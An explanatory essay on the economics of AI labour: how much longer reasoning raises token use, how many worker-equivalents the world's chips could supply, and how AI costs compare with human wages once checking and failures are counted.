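Feedback can partly make up for a model's inability to check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the models submit more than one answer added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. On the mathematics and programming tests, where the models could run code, this feedback increased the gain by only 2 to 4 points. An AI worker seldom has an answer key, so the gains without feedback are a better guide to most jobs.

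An accountant's work includes both kinds of task. When a set of books doesn't balance, a model can keep searching for the error and verify that it has found it. Deciding whether a customer is likely to pay an overdue bill depends more on judgement, and the model can't check its answer against the books that day.

How much a model gains from longer reasoning also depends on its ability. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more, possibly because the tasks were already within its reach.

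Mathematical proof is perhaps the best case for long reasoning, since a proof checker can test every step. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. A single success like this doesn't give a value of k. Measuring k would require counting all the tokens, including those in failed attempts, and testing how far the same model gets with fewer.

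### When more thinking lowers the bill

Reasoning effort and total cost don't always rise together. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives the total cost of running the model on the semi-private games. *Schema* (2026) reports that there are 55 of these games, so dividing the total by 55 gives an approximate cost per game.

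| Reasoning effort | Score, standard software | Cost per game | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

With the standard software, going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points and nearly halved the cost, so k measured in dollars was about 0.5. A tester who looked only at the effort setting would have expected the cost to rise. It probably fell because a model that reasons before moving needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request.

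The software around the model mattered even more. The standard version lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, so it has to work some things out again. OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on games the model solved with both versions. At maximum effort, the adapter cut the cost by a third and raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. A measured k can therefore include a lot of waste that better software would remove.

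### Misleading plateaus and generous budgets

A curve can flatten because the test has no harder questions left. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same 98.5% score on ARC-AGI-1 for recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. More reasoning can't raise a perfect score, but it might still help the same model with harder work.

The way a tester uses the tokens can also create a plateau. A single long attempt at HealthBench soon stopped improving, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same token budget among ten separate attempts, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 42% to 61%. The higher figures count a success if any of the ten answers is good enough. A user needs one answer, so the practical gain is smaller unless something can pick out the best of the ten.

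Large token budgets cause the opposite mistake, because a model may stop before reaching the limit. When the models received no feedback on FrontierMath, only 6% of their attempts used up the budget of 10 million tokens, and the other 94% ended because the models kept repeating the same answer. Anyone who assumed 10 million tokens per problem would overestimate k and undercount the workers.

AISI's token totals also include the text a model reads, and an agent may reread the same files and notes at every step. Reading generally takes less computing time per token than writing. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's estimate that a 100-million-token hacking run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or less than a dollar per million tokens. The article originally put the cost of such a run with Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at $12,500, by applying that model's writing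 price of $125 per million tokens to every token.

The headcount depends on the average number of tokens per completed task, which can be far below the limit needed for the hardest one. Suppose 8% of a company's tasks each take 50 million tokens and the other 92% each take 10 million. The average is 13.2 million, about a quarter of the 50-million limit, as long as the model stops when it finishes each task.

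## Recounting the workforce when tasks need more tokens

Karnofsky bases his headcount on the computation used for training. A more direct method is to divide P, the number of tokens a company's chips produce per day, by t, the average number of tokens an AI needs to do a person's day of work, including failed attempts.

### OpenAI's workforce in autumn 2025

Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI in October 2025, and estimated P from both the company's chips and its customers.

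OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run models. Epoch AI assumed that these chips reach only 5 to 30% of their theoretical speed when they generate text, which leaves about 10²⁵ operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which would allow roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that rate of growth, daily messages would have reached about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI guessed that a message averages 4,000 tokens, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day. It added 25% for businesses that use OpenAI's models in their own software, bringing the total to 20 trillion.

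Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by its figures for the tokens needed to do a day's work gives workforces of very different sizes.

| Tokens for a person's day of work | Where the figure comes from | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, low end | 24 million |
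| 8 million | GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

The figure of 80 million treats each of GPT-5's tokens as worth one token of human thought. GPT-5 needed more tokens than a person would on METR's tasks, but it can translate a text with far fewer. Epoch AI therefore gave weight to both methods, and its combined median is 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

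Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the figure covers only work that the AI can do. That limit still matters a year later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

The blog post *Compute as People* offers a partial check because it works from prices instead of tokens per day. It estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 chips would do 23 million hours of work every 24 hours, or 2.9 million eight-hour days. This is close to the bottom of the range from METR's tasks. Both estimates rely on METR's software tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates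 would give.

The post estimates that the world had 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which at its rate could do 8 million hours of work every hour. The post compares this with about a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could replace roughly 1% of them. But chips also run at night and at weekends, so if a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, the same chips would match 35 million employees, or 3.5% of knowledge workers.

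P and t must also count the same kind of token. *Compute as People* quotes figures for AI agents that spent eight hours on each research task. On average, an agent read about 29 million tokens per run and wrote about 500,000. Dividing the tokens a company's chips *write* by the tokens an agent *reads and writes* would undercount the workforce by a factor of about 60.

### Fewer workers or slower ones

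If reaching a higher level of performance takes 100 times as many tokens on every task, Epoch AI's 7 million worker-equivalents become 70,000. That is 1% of the original number, the same percentage as in Ord's argument about Amodei's "millions" of copies.

In the October 2025 version of that argument, Ord added that it may be better to think of the AI systems as 100 times slower rather than 100 times fewer. Amodei expected copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If each task took 100 times as long, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

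Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027, the leading AI company will be able to run about a million copies of a model at 50 times the speed of human thought, using 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people in the same time. If tasks took 100 times as many tokens, the same computing power would match only 500,000 people. The company could then run a million copies at half human speed, or 10,000 copies at 50 times human speed.

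If the company changes nothing else, each task takes longer, because each copy writes at the same rate as before and has more to write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users will accept. At that speed, writing 100,000 tokens takes 48 minutes, and 10 million takes more than three days.

To finish as quickly as before, the company could put 100 copies on each task. This works if the copies can reason in parallel, for example by each trying a different proof of the same theorem, but not if every step depends on the one before. The company could also make each copy faster by running fewer copies on each chip, but in Dean's example of specialised chips, a 30-fold increase in speed reduced total output by 93%.

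When jobs are separate and have no deadline, having fewer AI workers is much the same as having slower ones. Ten fast copies that each finish one audit a day will complete 1,000 audits in 100 days, and so will 1,000 slow copies that each take 100 days per audit. The main difference is that the fast copies deliver ten audits every day, while the slow ones deliver nothing until the last day.

Speed matters much more when somebody is waiting or the work has to happen in order. A customer won't wait 100 minutes for an answer that used to take one minute. A research project with 50 consecutive steps takes 40 hours if each step takes 48 minutes, but more than five months if each takes three days and seven hours.

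A small, fast workforce is also easier to organise. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that progress might be limited even with millions of automated researchers, because someone has to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If he is right, 10,000 fast copies could achieve more than a million slow ones that write the same amount of text in total.

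A count of AI agents therefore means little without the speed at which each agent runs. AA-AgentPerf, a hardware test that Artificial Analysis describes in *All articles*, measures the largest number of agents a system can run at once while each meets set speed targets.

### Two routes to the same ability

The earlier check of Ord's 1% figure assumed that 100 times more training and 100 times more inference improve ability equally. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more training takes roughly 1,000 times more inference, which widens the gap.

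Take a company whose chips can supply a million worker-equivalents. It wants the ability that 100 times more training compute would bring.

The company could do the extra training, but it would need 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time as before. Under the Chinchilla rule, each token would then take ten times as much computation, so the larger stock of chips could supply ten times as many worker-equivalents.

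If a developer keeps the same model and chips but uses 1,000 times more inference compute on each task, it can supply a thousandth as many AI workers.

| | More training | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 times | Same |
| Computation per token | 10 times | Same |
| Tokens per task | Same | 1,000 times |
| Computation per task | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Worker-equivalents | 10 million | 1,000 |

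The two workforces differ by a factor of 10,000, but a factor of 100 comes from the difference in chips. If the company that chose longer reasoning also bought 100 times as many chips, it could supply 100,000 worker-equivalents. That is 1% of 10 million, so Ord's figure is about right for two companies with equal numbers of chips.

The gap depends heavily on how much inference it takes to replace training. In his original essay, Ord suggested counting a tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, and the studies he cites support values from 0.5 to 1. With a value of 1, the company needs only 100 times more inference, and the workforces differ by a factor of 1,000. With 0.5, it needs 10,000 times more, and the factor is 100,000. Ruiloba Portilla's data on newer models suggested about 200 times more inference, for a factor of 2,000.

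Longer reasoning is available immediately, whereas a company might need years to acquire 100 times as many chips. Until then, longer reasoning could give the company 1,000 very capable AI workers instead of none.

### When only some work needs long reasoning

The main reply to these calculations is that a company doesn't have to use long reasoning for everything.

Let f be the share of work, measured in human hours, that needs k times the usual number of tokens. The rest of the work, 1 − f, needs the usual number, t. A day's work then takes an average of

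t(1 − f) + tfk = t(1 − f + fk)

tokens, and the workforce shrinks to

1 ÷ (1 − f + fk)

of its former size.

Suppose an AI accountant normally uses a million tokens for a day's work, but 5% of the work needs 100 times as many tokens as usual. That 5% takes 5 million tokens and the rest takes 950,000, for a total of 5.95 million. The same supply of tokens then supports about 17% as many workers. Epoch AI's 7 million worker-equivalents would become about 1.2 million, compared with 70,000 if every task needed long reasoning.

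| Share of work that needs long reasoning | Workforce left at k = 10 | Workforce left at k = 100 | Workforce left at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% | 36% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

In the accountant's case, 24 minutes of the day use 84% of the tokens. A company that was short of chips could give the work in those 24 minutes to a human accountant and have the AI do everything else, with no loss of capacity. This would not work if the company wants AI for the difficult part, as it might in scientific research.

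Nobody seems to have measured f. The share of *tokens* that goes to demanding work is easier to find, but it isn't enough to work out f. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, handled 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*), so agents used 84% of the tokens. If their work takes 100 times as many tokens per human hour as the rest, it makes up only 5% of all the work. If it takes ten times as many, it makes up 34%. These estimates also treat all agent work as long reasoning, although much of it is rereading.

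The reply works only if the model can already do most of the job without long reasoning. Some models may reach human level in accounting only by reasoning at length about every set of books. For them, f is close to 100% and Ord's 1% holds. As models become able to do harder work, customers will probably give them more of it, which would raise f over time. Better training could lower f by letting models do today's hard tasks with little reasoning.

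### Why long contexts cost more per token

A token takes more computing resources when the model has a lot of earlier text to take into account, partly because of attention and partly because of memory. The calculations of k so far leave out this difference.

Epoch AI worked out both costs for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model first reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and stores its results in a "KV cache", the running record from Dean's forecast. To generate each token of the answer, the chips must then read the parameters and each user's cache.

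The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read them, however many users share them. The cache for an 8,500-token text takes up about 280 megabytes, which the rack can read in half a microsecond. Reading the caches adds about 5% to the time with 100 users and more than 50% with 1,000. If each user's text were 16 times as long, reading 1,000 caches would take about nine times as long as reading the parameters.

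Once a rack serves enough users, the speed of its arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding more users only slows everyone down. Epoch AI calculates that this happens at about 870 users per rack with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but at 130 with prompts of 25,000.

Epoch AI then adjusted its model to fit 111 test runs on real chips. For the shorter prompts, this lowered the estimate for each rack from 640,000 to 400,000 written tokens per second.

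### The world's supply of tokens

Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens these chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The last two columns below divide those results by Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the tokens needed for a day's work. The estimates for a day's work are partly based on GPT-5, but Kimi K2.6 has a similar score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

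| Prompt length in tokens | Tokens written per second | Tokens written per day | Worker-equivalents at 240,000 tokens a day | Worker-equivalents at 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1,700 trillion | 7.2 billion | 216 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 520 trillion | 2.2 billion | 65 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 43 trillion | 180 million | 5.4 million |

The largest workforce in the table is more than 1,300 times the smallest, even though both assume the same chips and model. Work that takes many tokens also tends to involve long texts, so the smallest figure, 5.4 million, is a better guide to difficult work by agents. The largest figure is closer to the workforce the chips could supply for short, easy questions.

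The drop from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million comes mostly from the model reading longer prompts. Epoch AI assumed that the model writes 1,000 tokens per request, so it reads 128 tokens for each one it writes at the longest prompt length, compared with eight at the shortest. The chips process about 180 billion tokens per second, read and written, with short prompts and 65 billion with long ones, so on average each token takes nearly three times as much chip time with long prompts.

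The figure for long prompts is probably too low for real agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, but an agent can usually reuse the cache from its previous step. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report a reuse rate of over 95% for the coding-agent work in their benchmark. They also report that long, multi-step agent work now makes up most of the traffic on commercial systems, so the bottom of the table matters more than it would have a few years ago.

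Token use at some large technology companies would strain this supply if it spread to other software engineers. From a report of Meta's total usage, Epoch AI estimated that the company's staff each used about a million written tokens a day. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day each used amounts in this range, they would need between 14 and 350 trillion tokens a day. With the longest prompts, the chips in the table could write only 43 trillion. These engineers are still doing their jobs, so the tokens assist them but don't necessarily replace any of their hours.

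Epoch AI expected the supply to grow 3.4-fold a year for a given model and prompt length. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At these 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold rates, a 100-fold increase in tokens per task would cancel out three to four years of growth.

In a newer estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of memory production to estimate how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027. Agents using the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with 8 billion for agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, writes that 30 to 60 million agents could run at once with Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4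 Pro. Choosing the more capable model therefore reduces the number of agents by a factor of about 30 to 60, not counting any difference in how long each one has to reason.

The estimate of 140 to 700 million employees is based on hours of running time, so longer reasoning doesn't change it. But an agent spends more hours on a task that needs 100 times as many tokens. Suppose an hour of a leading agent's time matches an hour of a person's on ordinary work, but 5% of the work needs 100 times as many tokens. The agents would then do the work of about 24 to 120 million employees.

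That would also take every chip, whereas Li and Bye's revenue estimate assumes that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, which would leave those customers 5 to 24 million worker-equivalents. No single developer would control all of those, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

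## Comparing the cost of an AI worker with a human wage

A company with enough chips to run an AI worker will usually want one only if it costs less than a person. Toby Ord used METR's test results to compare the two, and found that some leading models cost about as much per hour of work as an engineer and that the hourly cost was rising. Redwood Research also used METR's test results, but found that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend.

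Ord's hourly cost is the cost of running an AI on a task, divided by the hours the task takes a person. Redwood Research's cost ratio is the inference cost of a completed task, divided by the cost of a person doing it. If a model uses $24 of computing on a job that takes an engineer two hours, its hourly cost is $12. If the engineer costs $120 an hour, the cost ratio is 10%.

Both measures adjust for task length, so a model that costs more only because it does longer tasks stays as competitive with people as before.

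### Ord's lines of constant hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord examined whether the rise in METR's time horizons depended on rising costs. He used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that shows the 50% time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task. He chose this over METR's actual spending because METR lets each model run until its performance has plateaued, and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to reach the plateau.

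Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line. If r is the hourly cost, C the spending per task and H the time horizon, then C = rH, or

log H = log C − log r

The line has a slope of 1 for any value of r, and a lower hourly cost moves it to the left. Ord drew such lines on the chart and used them to find two points on each model's curve.

The sweet spot is the point where one of these lines just touches the curve, and it is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Doubling the spending more than doubles the time horizon before that point and less than doubles it afterward.

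Ord put the saturation point, which marks the start of the plateau, where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He chose a tenth because that is roughly where the curves start to look flat, and he admits that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Where on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
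| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Cheapest | $120 |

At $13 an hour, GPT-5 uses about $10 of computing on a 45-minute task. At $120 an hour, it uses $240 on a two-hour task. The cost rises about 25-fold for a horizon less than three times as long.

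Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. He concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend shows what AI can do when cost is almost no constraint, and practical uses will fall further behind it.

### Ord's own doubts

The highest prices in the table are the least certain. METR didn't have final prices for OpenAI's newer models, so it estimated them from those of o1, an older, expensive model. Ord suspected that the true costs could be several times lower, and advised against relying on the finding that some models cost as much as an engineer. On a later METR chart that measures tokens instead of dollars, OpenAI's reasoning models are closer to the others, which supports Ord's suspicion.

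Some of the models also gave an answer only when their budget had almost run out. Their curves look flat and then jump at the end, which makes it hard to say where the plateau starts. Ord also had only a few models, didn't plot hourly cost against release date, and judged the trend by eye.

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised the further problem that METR's curves show how an agent performs when it is cut off partway through a run with a large budget. An agent told from the start that it had only $5 might work differently and achieve more. The curves therefore overstate the minimum cost of reaching a given time horizon, and Ord agreed that they don't show the best possible result for each budget.

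Ord called his result "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum that month.

### Redwood Research's cost ratio

Redwood Research published its reply on 27 March 2026. It took the token counts for individual runs, and the estimated cost of a person doing the same task, from METR's records. It then priced the tokens using OpenRouter's listings and calculated the cost ratio for each run.

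For each model, the analysis used successful runs on tasks that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% time horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, this range is about 95 to 155 minutes. The median cost ratio of those runs was about 3% for the leading models, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer. The ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

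Redwood Research then tested whether the growth in horizons depended on expensive runs. It imagined a company that spends no more than a fixed share of the human cost on any task, and defined the affordable horizon as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within that limit. Redwood Research calculated this chance by multiplying the probability that the model completes the task by the probability that a successful run stays within the limit. If a model completes 80% of tasks of some length and 70% of those successes are affordable, the chance is 56%, so tasks of that length fall within the affordable horizon.

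Horizons doubled about every three months with no limit on spending, and every 3.0 to 3.3 months when spending was limited to a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. The strictest limit allows $3.75 for each hour of a $120-an-hour engineer's work. These doubling times mean 12- to 16-fold growth a year, a little faster than the tenfold growth reported in *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated figures.

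This is the strongest part of the reply because it tests Ord's worry directly. If longer horizons had depended on high spending, a strict spending limit should have slowed the trend a great deal. But some models dropped out under the strictest limits, so the trend there is based on fewer models.

### Why the two methods disagree

Ord divided a spending limit by a time horizon. According to Redwood Research, the tasks that determine the limit are much longer than the horizon.

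METR calculates a model's 50% horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of all lengths. A success on a four-hour task therefore raises the horizon even if the horizon is under two hours. That success counts only if the spending limit is high enough to cover the task. Ord's method then divides the cost of the long task by the shorter horizon.

A hypothetical model costs exactly $3 for each hour of human work, however long the task, so a four-hour task costs $12. If the model needs successes on four-hour tasks to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, the spending limit has to be $12. Ord's method then gives $12 ÷ 1.6 = $7.50 an hour, although the true cost is $3.

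The difference in length accounts for a factor of 2.5 here, but Redwood Research found that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by 9 to 64 times. Most of the gap probably comes from variation between tasks, since a spending limit must cover the most expensive successes that affect the horizon, while the median is the cost of a typical success. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

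An employer pays for what the AI uses, so Redwood Research's figures are a better estimate of the cost. Ord's figures are also off by a factor that varies from 9 to 64 between models, which makes his upward trend hard to trust. They show only how much a company must be willing to spend on any single task to get a model's full horizon.

Even then, the expensive runs may cost much less than a person. At Ord's rate, an engineer would cost $480 for a four-hour task, so a run that used $20 of computing would cost about 4% as much.

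Ord commented on a draft of the reply but doesn't seem to have published a response since. Epoch AI has separately objected that his analysis covers only models that were the best available at release, and so leaves out later falls in price.

### Testing the 3%

Redwood Research's figure also has a weakness, because it counts only successful runs and a model may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Redwood Research acknowledges this possibility, which may explain why cost ratios fell as tasks got longer. When it included failed runs, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but changed little for most other models. Restricting the comparison to tasks that each model completes 80% of the time also left the ratios well below 100%.

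The prices are approximate. METR's data give only the total tokens for each run, so Redwood Research assumed the model read half of them and wrote the other half. Agents mostly read, which is cheaper, so this would make the ratio of AI cost to human wage too high. OpenRouter also listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price. Redwood Research checked its estimates against the exact cost of a few runs and found them reasonable.

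There may also be too little data for either side to be confident. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's data had only 14 samples between one and four hours, the range where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. METR has since enlarged its task set, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

A more serious problem is that the tasks are tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can grade. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the overall quality of their work. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automated tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

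The estimate of the human cost is probably too high as well. METR hires skilled people to do each task, but like new employees, they don't know the project. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner and cost less.

These corrections multiply. At the 50% horizon, about half of all runs fail, and if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success doubles from 3% to 6% of the human cost. If only half of the apparent successes are good enough to use, the cost doubles again to 12%. If an experienced employee would take a third of the time METR's contractor took, the cost triples to 36%. The last two corrections are guesses for METR's tasks, but the AI is still much cheaper than the person with all three applied.

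### How much longer the model could think

At a cost ratio of 3%, the model could use about 33 times as many tokens per task before it cost as much as a person. If better performance took 10 times as many tokens, the ratio would rise to 30%. If it took 100 times as many, the AI would cost three times as much as the person.

Redwood Research's result shows that models had reached the abilities METR measured without being expensive to run. But using an ability that appears only after 100 times more reasoning could still cost more than a human wage when it first becomes available.

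Redwood Research accepts that the first AI systems with human-level intelligence might cost more than people, but argues that extra spending can only make new abilities available sooner. METR's trend was achieved at a low ratio of AI cost to human wage. If it continues, companies will get the same abilities cheaply a little later, and anyone who needs them sooner can pay for longer reasoning. Ord's concern would apply again if the trend stopped being cheap because future progress relied more on longer reasoning than past progress did.

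### Where people become the better buy

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) has since compared AI agents and people on a harder kind of work. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, so further improvement was hard to find.

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more below that budget, and the person does above it.

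To estimate what people could achieve, METR first interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both approaches suggested that cutting the training time by 1% took very roughly 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

It then let six models work on the problem, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 with $2,300. At METR's estimated rate, a person paid $10,000 should find improvements of about 4%, compared with the roughly 1.5% that Opus 4.8 found.

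No single cost ratio describes these agents, because they were good value at first and poor value later. They quickly found small adjustments, after which extra spending produced smaller and smaller gains. METR's agents also had 32 expensive chips available throughout, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved only a small part of the total. METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would have changed the expenditure horizons much.

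The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what it costs a person to find a 1% improvement. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would drop to $120. At $10,000, it would be $14,400. The contest also covers only one problem, and stronger models have come out since.

Training times vary by chance from run to run, so METR had to check the agents' results carefully. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress, but when METR repeated the measurements, neither had improved anything. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had found and judged that only about 50 to 60% of the speedup came from changes worth keeping.

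### Paying for checks and failures

An employer has to pay for an AI's failures and for someone to find them. METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure AI agents, describes a formula by Erol and colleagues that divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. METR recommends counting all costs, not just inference. With the cost of checking written separately, the formula is

expected cost per success = (run cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

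Dividing by the success rate accounts for repeated attempts. An employer needs two attempts on average if half succeed, and four if a quarter succeed.

Suppose a software job takes an engineer 90 minutes, which costs $180 at $120 an hour. A model can attempt it for $1.30, about what GPT-5's successful runs cost, and succeeds half the time. An engineer spends 20 minutes checking each attempt, at a cost of $40. The expected cost per success is

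($1.30 + $40) ÷ 0.5 = $82.60

Of this, $2.60 is for tokens and $80 is for checking. The AI would cost 1.4% as much as the engineer if tokens were the only expense, but checking raises that to 46%. Making the tokens free would lower the total by only 3%.

When checking is this expensive, longer reasoning can save money. The next table assumes that the success rate rises to 80% with 10 times as many tokens and to 90% with 100 times as many.

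| Tokens | Run cost | Checking cost | Success rate | Cost per success | Share of the engineer's $180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number | $1.30 | $40 | 50% | $82.60 | 46% |
| 10 times as many | $13 | $40 | 80% | $66.25 | 37% |
| 100 times as many | $130 | $40 | 90% | $188.89 | 105% |

Using 10 times as many tokens lowers the total cost because the engineer has fewer failed attempts to check. At a success rate of 80%, the company could use about 20 times the usual number of tokens before the total cost exceeded that of the shorter runs. With 100 times as many tokens, the AI costs slightly more than the engineer.

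Checking may also take longer as AI takes on bigger jobs. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that a model needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human work.

### When trying again doesn't help

The formula works only if each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. METR's data show that this is often false. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

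Suppose the software jobs follow this pattern, and the model succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Its overall success rate is still 50%, but a failed first attempt suggests the model may be unable to do the job. Out of every six jobs, an average of three fail the first time: two that always fail and one from the mixed third. Retrying those three produces half a success on average, so the chance of success drops from one in two on the first attempt to one in six on the second.

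A second attempt costs $41.30 but saves only $30 on average, because it has a one-in-six chance of avoiding the engineer's $180 cost. The company should therefore give the job to the engineer after one failure. Each job then costs $41.30 for the AI's attempt plus, half the time, $180 for the engineer, or $131.30 on average. That is 73% of the cost of using the engineer for every job, compared with the formula's 46%.

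Companies could spend less if they knew in advance which jobs a model could handle. METR's survey describes a version of the formula that assigns each task to the model or the human expert, whichever is cheaper. In practice, a company would have to learn from experience which jobs to give the model, and it would pay for some failures while it learned.

### Failures that nobody notices

The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. A careless checker makes the AI look cheaper, because bad work counts as success.

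Let p be the success rate, m the share of failures that the checker misses, and L the cost of putting right each missed failure. The expected cost of an accepted piece of work is

(run cost + checking cost + (1 − p)mL) ÷ (p + (1 − p)m)

In the software example with the usual number of tokens, suppose the checker misses 20% of failures. The company then accepts 60% of attempts, and one in six of the accepted jobs is bad. Before counting the cost of fixing missed failures, each accepted job costs $68.83, compared with $82.60 under perfect checking. If each missed failure costs $500 to fix, the cost per accepted job rises to $152.17. If it costs $1,000, the cost per accepted job is $235.50, and the engineer is cheaper unless the engineer also makes expensive mistakes.

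METR says some tasks might be worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%, such as reliability-critical work that is hard to verify. If nobody can check the work and each failure costs $5,000, the average loss per job is $100 at a 98% success rate but $500 at 90%, far more than the $180 the engineer would charge.

Where software can check the work at almost no cost, tokens become the main expense again. If an automatic test caught every failure in the software example and the attempts were independent, each success would cost $2.60. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated time horizons for programming work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. It estimated that the best public models of March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years when their budget for tokens and experiments equaled the cost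 of a person doing the same job. At a 90% success rate, the horizon was much shorter.

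## Projecting how fast the cost of a given ability falls

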